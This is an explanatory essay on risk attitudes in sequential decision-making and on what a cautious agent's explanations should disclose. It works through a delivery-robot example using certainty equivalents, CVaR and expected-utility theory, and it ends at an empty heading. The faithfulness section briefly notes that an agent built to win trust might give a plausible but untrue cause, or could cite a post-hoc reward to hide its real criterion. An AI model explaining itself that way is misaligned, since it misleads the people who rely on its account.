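# Risk attitudes in explanations of decisions: what an agent that is not risk-neutral should tell a human

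## What is a risk attitude, and where does it enter a sequence of decisions?

A risk attitude is the way an agent, such as a person, company, robot or computer program, trades the average result of a choice against the spread of its possible results, or against the worst of them. An agent is risk-averse if it gives up some of the average to avoid bad results, risk-seeking if it gives up some of the average for a chance at a very good one, and risk-neutral if it considers only the average. In economics, accounts of the subject often begin with Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 discussion of the St Petersburg paradox, a game with an infinite average prize that few people would pay much to play. Designers of robots and planning software now build an aversion to bad outcomes into their systems, because a machine that does well on average can still occasionally do serious damage.

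Such a machine may have to explain its decisions to the people who own it, work beside it or are affected by the results. If it is not risk-neutral, the usual explanation, that the chosen action had the highest expected value (the best average outcome), can be false. Even when that explanation is true, it leaves out part of the reason.

### Decisions in sequence

Researchers usually describe a series of decisions under uncertainty as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state, which is the information that describes its situation, and picks an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to the action taken in the current state (Saulières, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action,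 not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the total reward over a run, and many authors shrink later rewards by a constant discount factor before adding them. When the numbers measure something unwelcome, such as minutes or repair bills, the sum is a total cost and the agent tries to keep it small.

Because the transitions are random, one policy can give different returns on different runs. The policy's return distribution lists the possible returns with their probabilities. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the average of this distribution, called the expected return, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest one. Many algorithms work with an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Two actions can have the same action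 value but very different return distributions.

A delivery robot has to reach a customer across a river. It can use a bridge, which takes 10 minutes with probability 0.9 and 40 minutes with probability 0.1, or a road, which always takes 15 minutes. The state is the fork where the two routes part, the actions are "bridge" and "road", and the costs are minutes. The road's return distribution is a single point at 15. The bridge's has two points, at 10 and 40, and its mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 minutes.

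### Averse, neutral and seeking

A risk attitude is easiest to see when the options have the same average payoff. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a sure payment of 50 with a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both are worth 50 on average. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, a risk-averse agent takes the sure 50, as most people do, and a risk-seeking agent takes the lottery. A risk attitude can also outweigh a difference in averages. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy averages 5.5, but a cautious designer may still prefer the first.

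The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure result that an agent finds exactly as good, and it shows how strong the agent's risk attitude is. *Particle Value Functions* (Maddison, Lawson and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a thought experiment in which the agent is offered a fixed return in place of one run through its environment. The certainty equivalent is the smallest return for which it would give up the run. The agent is risk-averse if this amount is below the average return and risk-seeking if it is above. For costs the direction is reversed, so a risk-averse robot would accept a sure journey somewhat longer than the bridge's average of 13 minutes to avoid the chance of a 40-minute one. The gap between the average and the certainty equivalent is called the risk premium.

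### Three ways to score a distribution of costs

To choose between policies, an agent has to turn each distribution into something it can rank. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, use the term risk metric for any rule that maps a random cost to a single number. They interpret the number as the deposit a certification agency would require from the robot's owner before allowing the robot to operate. If the cost is measured in minutes, the number is the time the owner should reserve for the trip. An agency that asks for the expected cost is risk-neutral, and one that asks for the worst possible cost is as risk-averse as it can be. Neither extreme suits every machine. Few passengers would be reassured that a car does not crash on average, and a car that aimed only to avoid crashes would never drive.

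Three metrics are enough to show the range. C stands for the total cost and E for the average over its distribution.

| Criterion | Formula | Bridge | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[C] | 13 min | 15 min | Bridge |
| Certainty equivalent, exponential utility, g = 0.05 per minute | (1/g) ln E[exp(gC)] | 15.97 min | 15 min | Road |
| CVaR over the worst tenth | average of C over the worst 10% of outcomes | 40 min | 15 min | Road |

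The certainty equivalent depends on a utility function, which assigns a worth to each possible return. Maddison and colleagues note that an agent maximising the average of such a function avoids risk exactly when the function is concave, so that each further unit of return adds less than the one before. For costs, the matching curve bends upwards, so each further minute is worse than the one before. With the exponential curve and g = 0.05, the fortieth minute counts about four and a half times as much as the tenth. For the bridge, 10 minutes becomes exp(0.5) = 1.649 and 40 minutes becomes exp(2) = 7.389. Their average, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, is 2.223. Taking the natural logarithm, 0.799, and dividing by 0.05 gives a certainty equivalent of 15.97 minutes and a risk premium of 2.97 minutes.

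A positive g means risk aversion, a negative g means risk seeking, and as g approaches zero the formula's result approaches the mean. At g = 0.02 the bridge is equivalent to a certain 13.95 minutes, so a mildly averse robot still takes it, and it stops doing so only when g exceeds about 0.037. At g = −0.05 the bridge is equivalent to a certain 11.62 minutes, so the robot would choose it even over a road certain to take 12 minutes. An onlooker therefore learns little about a robot's risk attitude from a single trip over the bridge, since risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking robots may all take it.

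For small g the certainty equivalent is close to the mean plus g/2 times the variance, so people often describe this criterion as a penalty on spread. The approximation can be rough. The bridge has a variance of 81, and at g = 0.05 the approximation gives 15.03 minutes, nearly a tie with the road, while the exact figure is 15.97. A plain penalty on variance can also favor an option that is clearly worse. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with another whose costs in the same four circumstances are 2, 2, 3 and 4. Nobody should prefer the second, because its cost is never lower and is sometimes higher. But its mean plus variance is 3.44, against 3.75 for the first, so minimizing that sum selects it.

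CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, describe it for sequences of decisions as the mean total cost in the worst fraction α of runs. The exact definition is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(C) dτ,

where VaR_τ, the value at risk, is the smallest cost that the outcome exceeds with probability at most τ. The worst tenth of bridge crossings are just the 40-minute ones, so the answer there is 40. Over the worst fifth it is 25, because half of those runs take 40 minutes and half take 10, and over all runs it is the mean again. The road wins for any fraction below 60 per cent.

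Many texts shorten the definition to "the average cost, given that the cost is at least the value at risk". Rigter and colleagues point out that this version is for continuous distributions. It fails on the bridge, where the cost exceeds 10 minutes with probability exactly 0.1. The value at risk at that level is therefore 10, and the average of all outcomes of 10 minutes or more is 13, the ordinary mean. Value at risk is also a poor guide on its own, because it marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure the costs beyond that point. Majumdar and Pavone construct a case in which a one-in-five chance of a cost of ten billion has a lower value at risk than a one-in-five chance of a cost of 3.

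CVaR can also miss differences between options. If it is computed over the worst tenth of outcomes, a bridge that took 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 15 minutes otherwise would score 15, the same as the road, even though the bridge is never slower and usually faster. Rigter and colleagues show that several policies can share the best CVaR, and they break the tie by choosing the one with the lowest expected cost.

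The certainty equivalent accounts for every outcome, but its parameter g depends on the unit of time. A g of 0.05 per minute is a different attitude from 0.05 per hour, so a listener needs the unit to interpret the number. The certainty equivalent also does not scale in proportion to the stakes. When every time in the example is doubled, CVaR doubles from 40 to 80, but the certainty equivalent at the same g more than doubles, from 15.97 to 41.35. Proportional scaling is one of six properties that Majumdar and Pavone require of a sensible risk metric for robots. The mean, the worst case and CVaR have all six, but the exponential certainty equivalent has three. It is still the most widely used measure in risk-sensitive dynamic decision making, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz attribute mainly to its manageable mathematics.

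The sign of the parameter can also mislead anyone who infers a risk attitude from a system's settings, because conventions differ. Maddison and colleagues apply the formula to rewards, where a negative parameter means risk aversion. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also use rewards, but they add minus signs to the formula so that a positive parameter means risk aversion.

### Where the attitude sits

Which route the robot takes depends on the probabilities, the travel times and the rule that scores the resulting distribution. The risk attitude is in the scoring rule. A change in any of the three can produce the same choice, so an observer can mistake a different estimate of the probabilities or times for caution. A risk-neutral robot that put the chance of a slow crossing at 0.2 would calculate an average of 16 minutes for the bridge and choose the road. So would a risk-neutral robot that had the probabilities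 right but thought a slow crossing took 70 minutes.

Writing the caution into the costs, instead of using a separate rule, works for one trip, but over several steps the converted costs no longer add up to the converted total. If we replace 10, 15 and 40 minutes by their exponentials at g = 0.05, the plain average favours the road for one trip, at 2.12 against 2.22. Two road trips take 30 minutes, whose exponential is 4.48, but the exponentials of the two separate trips add up to 4.23.

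Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They consider two reward functions that score single steps and rank all conceivable runs in the same order. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, the return under one is a stretched and shifted version of the return under the other. A step-by-step reward therefore cannot express a curved function of the return, such as the exponential, quadratic and other standard utilities of risk aversion. One exception is a known environment whose possible runs branch like a tree and never rejoin, where a step-by-step reward can express any curve. But the designer would need detailed knowledge of that environment, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in another. Majumdar and Pavone object to the same shortcut on practical grounds. They say it can quickly become "cost function hacking" and may leave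 the robot behaving irrationally.

So the attitude generally applies to the run as a whole. Static risk, as Rigter and colleagues call it, applies a risk metric once, to the total cost, so the best action can depend on what the agent has already spent or earned. Dynamic risk applies a metric at each step and nests the results inside one another. This keeps judgments made at different times consistent, but Majumdar and Pavone concede that the nested number is harder to interpret than a metric of the total, which is a drawback when the agent has to explain its decision to a human.

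### What an explanation is for

Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action in a given situation. A risk attitude is a feature of the policy, but people will mostly encounter it through single actions, such as when a robot takes a longer route and they want to know why.

They may want to know for several reasons. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work in philosophy and psychology, puts learning first: people look for a stable picture of someone or something so that they can predict and control it. Predicting a robot's choices takes more than knowing that it avoids risk. If roadworks lengthen the trip by road to 17 minutes, the robot with g = 0.05 switches to the bridge, which it rates at 15.97, while the robot that minimises CVaR over the worst tenth stays on the road,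 although both avoid risk.

Miller uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. That is of little use to an engineer looking for faults, who needs to see the probabilities and the value of g that the system used to tell whether a probability was wrong or g was too high. A customer who contests a late delivery needs the same information, because whether a slow crossing had a one-in-ten chance is a factual question, but how much weight the robot should have given that chance depends on whose caution should count.

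Miller's main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why something happened rather than something else they had in mind, which Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls the foil. The foil is often unstated, but the right answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. If someone asks the robot why it chose the road rather than the bridge, it should say that the bridge is two minutes faster on average but has a one-in-ten chance of taking 40 minutes, and that it gives that chance extra weight. If they ask why it chose the road rather than waiting until evening, it would need to give a different answer.

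An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. Miller allows that an agent built to win trust might sometimes do better by giving a convincing cause than the true one, and a standard of faithfulness has to rule this out.

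It is easy to give an unfaithful explanation of a risk-sensitive choice. Skalse and Abate observe that any fixed policy that picks a definite action in each state has the best average under some step-by-step reward. An explainer could therefore always construct such a reward for a cautious robot after the fact, and correctly report that the road had the highest expected value under that reward. If the robot had actually minimised CVaR, the report would be unfaithful.

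It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the system would not need one. They want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests whose results can differ across models and tasks. A planner with an explicit criterion is easier to check than a language model because the formula and its parameter are in the code, and anyone with access can compare them with what the robot tells its owner.

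## Why should an explanation mention the risk attitude at all?

An engineer can compare a planner's formula with the robot's account of its choice only if that account covers risk. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) review methods for explaining agents that learn by trial and error, then propose three requirements, or pillars, for a truthful explanation: it should be proactive, take account of the risk attitudes of the parties involved, and admit the limits of what the agent knew and could compute.

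A proactive explanation covers both what triggered an action and the consequences the agent expected. If someone asks why a self-driving car stopped, a reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it, while a proactive one adds that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian and might have killed them. Krajna and colleagues accept that the reactive explanation is often enough, because listeners fill in the rest from experience. It works less well when listeners lack that experience, or when the point of an action only becomes clear much later, as with many moves in chess or Go.

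Under uncertainty, an action has several possible consequences, and Krajna and colleagues expect people to want to know the worst, the best and the likely ones. But knowing these doesn't explain a choice unless the listener also knows how the agent weighed them against each other.

The third pillar concerns agents that can miss opportunities and overlook risks because they work with incomplete information or approximate calculations. Their errors can be mistaken for a risk attitude. For example, a robot can look cautious because it overestimates the chance of a slow crossing.

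Krajna and colleagues set the standard this high because an explainer may want to mislead. In their example, a bank refuses a loan on illegal grounds and gives the customer another reason that fits everything the customer knows, so the customer never goes to court. A company could hide a risk attitude in the same way. Suppose a delivery company pays for its robot's time but not for late parcels, and sets the robot to minimise average travel time. When a parcel takes 40 minutes, the company tells the customer that the bridge is the faster route. The bridge is faster on average, but this explanation gives the customer no reason to ask who decided that a one-in-ten chance of a 40-minute trip was acceptable, or whether the customer's own caution should have counted.

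### Six versions of a shortest-path problem

To illustrate the pillars, Krajna and colleagues use an agent that looks for the shortest path between two points in a network. They vary whether the environment involves chance, whether other agents act in it, and whether the agent's policy picks a definite action or draws one at random. They set out to cover all eight combinations but sketch six.

| Environment | Agents | Policy | What the explanation should show about risk |
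|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One | Deterministic | Nothing |
| Stochastic | One | Deterministic | The distribution of path lengths from the current position, with measures of risk |
| Stochastic | One | Stochastic | The same distribution, the reason for acting at random, and what an average means for a single trial |
| Deterministic | Several | Deterministic | How the choice changes with the risk attitude |
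| Deterministic | Several | Stochastic | What acting at random means over a small number of trials |
| Stochastic | Several | Stochastic | How the choice changes with the risk attitude, with uncertainty from both chance and other agents |

Without chance or other agents, every path has one known length, so the explanation can consist of the shortest path, a list of the best alternatives and a proof that none of them is shorter.

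When chance affects the journey, Krajna and colleagues would simulate the policy many times and draw a heat map of the roads the simulated trips use. They would do the same for other first moves so the listener can compare them. To cover risk, they would add the probability distribution of path lengths. For the delivery robot at its fork, the explanation would give both possible times for the bridge, with their probabilities, and the certain 15 minutes for the road.

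This falls short of their own second pillar, because the distribution describes the risk but not the agent's attitude to it. A risk-neutral robot and a cautious one could show the listener the same numbers at the same fork and then take different routes.

If the agent can't observe its whole situation, the best policy may be to act partly at random, and the explainer then has to account for the randomness too. Krajna and colleagues add that maximising an expectation gives the best average over many trials, but people often make only one. This point applies far beyond such cases. The bridge crossing takes 13 minutes on average, but a customer waiting for a single parcel will wait either 10 minutes or 40.

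The average is more informative for a company that sends a hundred parcels. The bridge saves the company 200 minutes in total on average. It takes longer than the road in total only if at least 17 of the hundred crossings are slow, which has a probability of about 2 per cent if slow crossings occur independently.

Even over many trips, some cautious agents still avoid the bridge. Suppose the robot has to commit to one route for all hundred trips and scores the total time. If it minimises CVaR over the worst tenth of those totals, it takes the bridge, whose CVaR is about 1,465 minutes, compared with 1,500 for the road. If it uses the exponential certainty equivalent with g = 0.05 per minute, it still takes the road, because a risk premium of nearly 3 minutes per trip brings the bridge's total to about 1,600. A listener therefore needs to know what the attitude is and whether the agent applies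 it to each trip or to all of them together.

When there are several agents, the others' choices create uncertainty even if the roads are perfectly predictable. Krajna and colleagues imagine an adversary that can lengthen one stretch of road at each step. They would show the listener simulated trips against an idealised opponent. They would also do a sensitivity analysis, recomputing the decision under different risk attitudes to see where it changes.

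A small example shows why the risk attitude matters. One route takes 10 minutes and another takes 12, and an adversary who chooses at the same moment as the agent can add 10 minutes to either. An agent that always takes the shorter route never needs more than 20 minutes. An agent that picks its route by tossing a fair coin averages 16 minutes whatever the adversary does, but some of its trips may take 22. The agent should therefore toss the coin if it wants the lowest average it can guarantee, but always take the shorter route if it wants the shortest worst-case trip.

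Krajna and colleagues propose this analysis only for cases with several agents, but it would be just as useful for one robot at a fork. It would show that the robot switches from the bridge to the road at a g of about 0.037. The robot would still have to report its own g, since the analysis only shows what it would do at each value.

All six sketches assume that the agent can calculate its best policy exactly, so they barely address the third pillar. Krajna and colleagues also report no experiments, so they did not test whether people understand these displays or whether knowing an agent's risk attitude helps people predict its choices.

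### What a listener could get wrong

Without such a test, the best available evidence comes from working out what a reasonable listener would conclude from an explanation that leaves out the risk attitude.

People who don't know an agent's risk attitude are likely to misjudge the situation it faces. A customer knows that the bridge takes either 10 or 40 minutes, sees the robot take the road, and assumes that it wants the lowest average time. Under that assumption, the road is the better choice only if the chance of a slow crossing is above one in six. The true chance is one in ten, so the customer believes the bridge is worse than it is and may avoid it needlessly.

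An explanation that leaves out the risk attitude can also lead the listener to mispredict the robot's next choice. Suppose a robot with g = 0.02 per minute takes the bridge and explains that "the bridge is faster on average." If every time then doubles, the bridge takes 20 or 80 minutes and the road takes 30. The bridge is still faster on average, at 26 minutes, so the listener expects the robot to take it again. But the robot takes the road, because the bridge's certainty equivalent is now 30.4 minutes.

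A listener can also expect a risk-neutral robot to be cautious. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, suggests that users may be more open to treating a system as human-like when it makes a series of decisions. Someone who would take the road might then expect the robot to be equally careful. If the robot is risk-neutral and arrives after 40 minutes, that person may think it has malfunctioned, even though it did what its designer intended.

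### When it can be left out

One can reasonably object to including the risk attitude in every explanation. Risk-neutral objectives are common, and Krajna and colleagues say researchers usually choose them because they are the simplest to compute. For a risk-neutral agent, "I take the route with the lowest average time" already states the attitude, and a separate passage about risk would add little.

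Showing how other risk attitudes would change the decision takes more work. Krajna and colleagues suggest either storing solutions for several attitudes and interpolating between them, or adjusting the solution when a user supplies an attitude. Both approaches need a suitable model. A predictive model with the agent's current policy built in can forecast what that policy will do, but is of limited use for comparing it with other policies. A model that keeps the environment separate from the policy can predict the effects of different decisions, but takes more computation.

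The listener's time is also limited. Heat maps, a probability distribution and a sensitivity analysis are a lot to give someone who only wants to know why a parcel is late. Krajna and colleagues warn that large problems produce too many explanations, and that limited computing power and human memory force a compromise that reduces accuracy. These limits are a good reason not to show every customer all the displays, but they hardly count against adding one clause saying that the robot gives extra weight to long delays. That clause would be enough to prevent the customer's false belief about the bridge.

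Even that clause is unnecessary when nothing is uncertain or when one option is better whatever happens. If the road took 45 minutes, for example, the bridge would be faster on every trip, and any sensible risk attitude would favour it. The effect of the risk attitude can also be too small to matter. If a slow crossing took 12 minutes instead of 40, a robot with g = 0.05 would treat the bridge as only about half a second slower than its average crossing time.

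The designer can use a sensitivity analysis to find these cases without showing anyone the results. If the robot would make the same choice under every plausible risk attitude, it can leave its attitude out when explaining that choice. An owner who wants to predict what the robot will do on other trips still needs to know its attitude.

### How far the field has taken this up

Krajna and colleagues state that most research assumes risk neutrality, but they don't count the studies that do. They classify existing methods by the scope and timing of the explanation, how far ahead it looks, the type of environment, the type of policy and the number of agents. They don't classify methods by risk attitude, so their review doesn't show which ones could report it.

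Saulières surveys more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and draws on twelve earlier reviews, including their paper. The survey defines the agent's goal as maximizing expected return. Its main text includes a few methods for informing people about danger, for example by identifying what leads to risky states or by showing best and worst cases, but it doesn't treat the agent's attitude to risk as something to explain. Saulières concludes that the field needs more comparisons between methods, better metrics, more user studies and better interfaces. Only 55 of the 238 works that fall directly within the field include a user study, so the lack of tests with listeners isn't limited to work on risk attitudes.

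The overview by Baier and colleagues grew out of a 2024 seminar and covers planning and robotics as well as reinforcement learning. They point out that it can be hard to convey even what a policy is meant to accomplish, and that multiple objectives, constraints, partial observability and model uncertainty can make this harder. The body of the overview does not discuss risk attitudes, but individual papers may, since an overview can describe only a small part of the work in a broad field.

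Baier and colleagues say what an explainer might need to tell people about a reinforcement learning task: its states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor. But describing all five completely would not explain why the delivery robot took the road, because a risk-neutral robot facing the same five could have taken the bridge.

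## Does "it had the highest expected utility" explain a cautious choice?

A designer could try to close this gap by having the robot cite expected utility in its explanation. The road did not have the best expected time, but it had the highest expected utility for the robot with the exponential curve and g = 0.05, so that robot can truthfully say so. How much this explains depends on what the utility function represents, which economists and philosophers have disputed since at least the 1950s. It also depends on whether the robot maximises expected utility at all, because some cautious agents don't.

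### What the theorem guarantees

The usual authority for expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities. The bridge is a lottery, and so, trivially, is the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the theorem's four conditions, or axioms:

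- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a given chance of L, with N otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of M, with N otherwise.

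If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when

Σ p_L(x) u(x) ≥ Σ p_M(x) u(x),

where p_L(x) is the probability of outcome x under L. The preferences fix this function except for its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to build the utility function from preferences, and its method works for the delivery robot. If a 10-minute trip has a utility of 1 and a 40-minute trip has a utility of 0, the utility of a certain 15-minute trip is the probability of a fast crossing at which the robot would find the bridge equally good. For the robot with g = 0.05, that utility is 0.918. The real bridge is fast with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9 and the robot takes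 the road. A risk-neutral robot gives 15 minutes a utility of 0.833, so it takes the bridge.

The theorem derives the function u from the robot's preferences. It shows that the robot chooses as if it were maximising the average of u, but not how the robot reached its choices or whether u measures anything apart from those choices.

In a series of decisions, the outcomes are whole runs, and the four axioms alone allow each run to have any utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a fifth axiom, memorylessness, under which the past doesn't affect how the agent ranks its possible futures. Each step then has a reward and a multiplier that scales the utility of everything after it. The exponential utility has this form. A step of c minutes has the reward 1 − exp(gc) and the multiplier exp(gc), so two 15-minute road trips at g = 0.05 have a utility of −1.117 + 2.117 × (−1.117) = −3.48, which equals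 1 − exp(0.05 × 30), the utility of a single 30-minute trip. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom and generally cannot express such a curve.

### A summary of choices or a measure of what matters

On one reading, a utility function is only a convenient summary of an agent's preferences. The encyclopedia associates this view with mid-twentieth-century decision theorists, such as Kenneth Arrow, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, and with contemporary economists. The strictest form of the view, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, adds that an agent's choices always match its preferences. On the other reading, utility is a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire. The French economist Maurice Allais and the philosopher Paul Weirich hold this view.

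Reports of which view is more popular seem to conflict. Okasha (2015) says in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real and economists treat them as mere representations of preference. But Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, finds more support among contemporary philosophers for constructivism, the view that utility has no content apart from preferences, and cites Patrick Maher, John Broome and James Dreier. Both reports can be right, because someone may believe that utility is a real state of mind and also that preferences completely determine what it is.

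If utility is only a summary of the robot's preferences, "the road had the highest expected utility" means that the robot preferred the road. That doesn't explain its caution, and a customer who has just watched it take the road learns almost nothing. The summary is still useful for predicting other choices. For example, a robot that assigns a utility of 0.918 to a 15-minute trip would take a bridge that was slow only one time in twenty.

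If utility measures how much outcomes matter, the same sentence can give a reason for the choice. It implies that a 40-minute wait is bad enough, compared with waits of 10 and 15 minutes, to outweigh its low probability. The customer can then ask whether a long wait is that bad. But the explanation is circular again unless there is some evidence of the harm besides the robot's choices.

The debate is mostly about people, and software complicates it. If a planner's code contains the exponential formula, the planner did compute expected utilities and pick the highest, so that explanation accurately describes the computation. But it doesn't explain why the designer chose a curved utility function. An engineer who found g = 0.05 in the code still wouldn't know whether it reflects the harm of long delays or a dislike of gambling.

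### Two reasons for the same curve

Buchak separates the two reasons with two characters who prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be certain of getting something. Expected utility theory has to represent both preferences with a utility function in which the first $50 adds more than the second.

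Delivery robots can differ in the same way. One carries hot food, and each extra minute of delay spoils it more than the last. Another carries documents, and every minute of delay is equally bad for their owner, but the owner dislikes the chance of a very late arrival. Both robots take the road. The encyclopedia presents this as an objection to expected utility as an explanation, because a theory that is supposed to explain a choice should distinguish between such different reasons for it.

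Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, use two functions to separate the reasons without giving up expected utility. The value function v measures strength of preference between outcomes that are certain, so that equal differences in v represent equally important improvements. The utility function u predicts choices between lotteries.

Dyer and Sarin give the example of someone who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and a coin toss between none and eight. The toss is worth four oranges on average, so the usual definition makes this person risk-averse. But if going from none to three oranges matters to them exactly as much as going from three to eight, then three oranges is halfway between the prizes in value, and the element of chance has not affected the choice. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral. For smooth functions, they compare the curvature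 of the utility function u and the value function v, measured by −u″/u′ and −v″/v′, and call an agent relatively risk averse where the first is larger.

Raiffa, one of the earlier defenders of the summary reading, later worked on the same problem with David Bell in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988). They consider a person who is indifferent between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $5,000. The gamble's average is $2,500, and they ask how much of the $1,000 gap comes from strength of preference and how much from nervousness about the gamble, which they call intrinsic risk aversion. Dyer and Sarin's method gives an answer if the person can name the amount halfway in value between $0 and $5,000. If it is $2,000, $500 of the gap comes from the declining value of money and the other $500 from intrinsic risk aversion.

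The bridge's risk premium of 2.97 minutes splits in the same way. If every minute of delay matters equally, the whole premium comes from minding risk. If harm grows along the exponential curve with g = 0.05, none of it does. If harm grows more gently, with g = 0.02, the bridge's expected harm equals that of a certain 13.95-minute delay. The growing harm then accounts for 0.95 minutes of the premium, and minding risk accounts for the other 2.02.

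The split doesn't affect choices between lotteries over a single trip's delay, because u alone determines those. But it can affect choices that involve no uncertainty. Suppose a robot delivers to the same customer on two days and can schedule either waits of 10 and 40 minutes or a wait of 25 minutes on both days. If the total harm is the sum of each day's harm, the hot-food robot should prefer the two 25-minute waits. The document robot should be indifferent, since the total wait is 50 minutes either way and there is no risk to avoid.

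The weakness of this approach is that v is hard to measure. Dyer and Sarin consider asking people about lotteries, but this assumes that v and u are the same function, which is the point in dispute. John Harsanyi argued that they should coincide, while Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn objected that risk plays no part in the definition of strength of preference. Asking people what they would pay makes their answers depend on how much they value money as well. The remaining method is introspection, and its results can't be verified by observing choices.

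A designer can avoid some of this by writing the two parts separately. Dyer and Sarin report Bell and Raiffa's argument that a rational person's aversion to risk over value should be constant, which for a risk-averse person gives u = −exp(−kv), with k positive. If v is minus the number of minutes and k is 0.05, this is the robot's exponential curve again, but now the code shows that the caution is about risk. Dyer and Sarin also offer a hypothesis to test, without presenting data, that a person's relative risk attitude is the same for money, time and any other kind of outcome. If that held for a robot, k would help people predict how careful it is with fragile parcels as well as with time.

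### Caution that no utility curve can represent

Dyer and Sarin's document robot still obeys all four axioms, but many people's cautious choices violate them, as Allais argued in 1953 with two pairs of lotteries. In Buchak's version of the first pair, L1 gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and L2 an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. In the second, L3 gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, while L4 gives $1 million for certain. Most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3.

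No utility function allows both preferences. Preferring L1 to L2 requires

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

Once we subtract the shared 0.89 u($1m), preferring L4 to L3 requires the reverse inequality. In both pairs, choosing the riskier option replaces an 11 per cent chance of $1 million with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The pairs differ only in what happens the other 89 per cent of the time, which the independence axiom requires the agent to ignore. People don't ignore it, because in the second pair it makes the safer option a guaranteed $1 million.

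A utility curve can also fit an agent's small choices but not its large ones. Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility for money refuses, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Similarly, the robot with g = 0.05 would turn down an even chance of a 14-minute delay, however much time the other half of the gamble might save. An owner told only that the robot is "somewhat cautious about delays" would hardly expect this.

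Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a third ingredient to beliefs and utilities. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂ of probability p, the value is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p) [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

For a gamble with two outcomes, the agent takes the utility of the worse one and adds the possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the improvement and r is the agent's risk function. The function never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a probability of one half gets a weight of one quarter, so an agent with linear utility for money values a coin toss between nothing and $100 at $25. With more than two outcomes, the agent goes from the worst to the best and weights each improvement by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

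A risk function of this shape can produce the Allais choices, but only with some utilities. With r(p) = p² and u($0) = 0, the utility of $5 million must be between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million. If utility were linear, it would be five times as large, and the agent would prefer L3 to the guarantee. An agent with this r therefore needs both sources of caution, a declining value of additional money and extra weight on bad outcomes, to choose as most people do.

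Buchak insists that r, which measures how far an agent will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better, is neither a belief nor a desire. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), a report on AI systems that act with little supervision, illustrates this with Nate and Kate, who are planning dinner. They agree on how much better one restaurant is than the other, and that they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the better one. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the duller restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would not have enough information to choose for both of them.

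### The two-agent test

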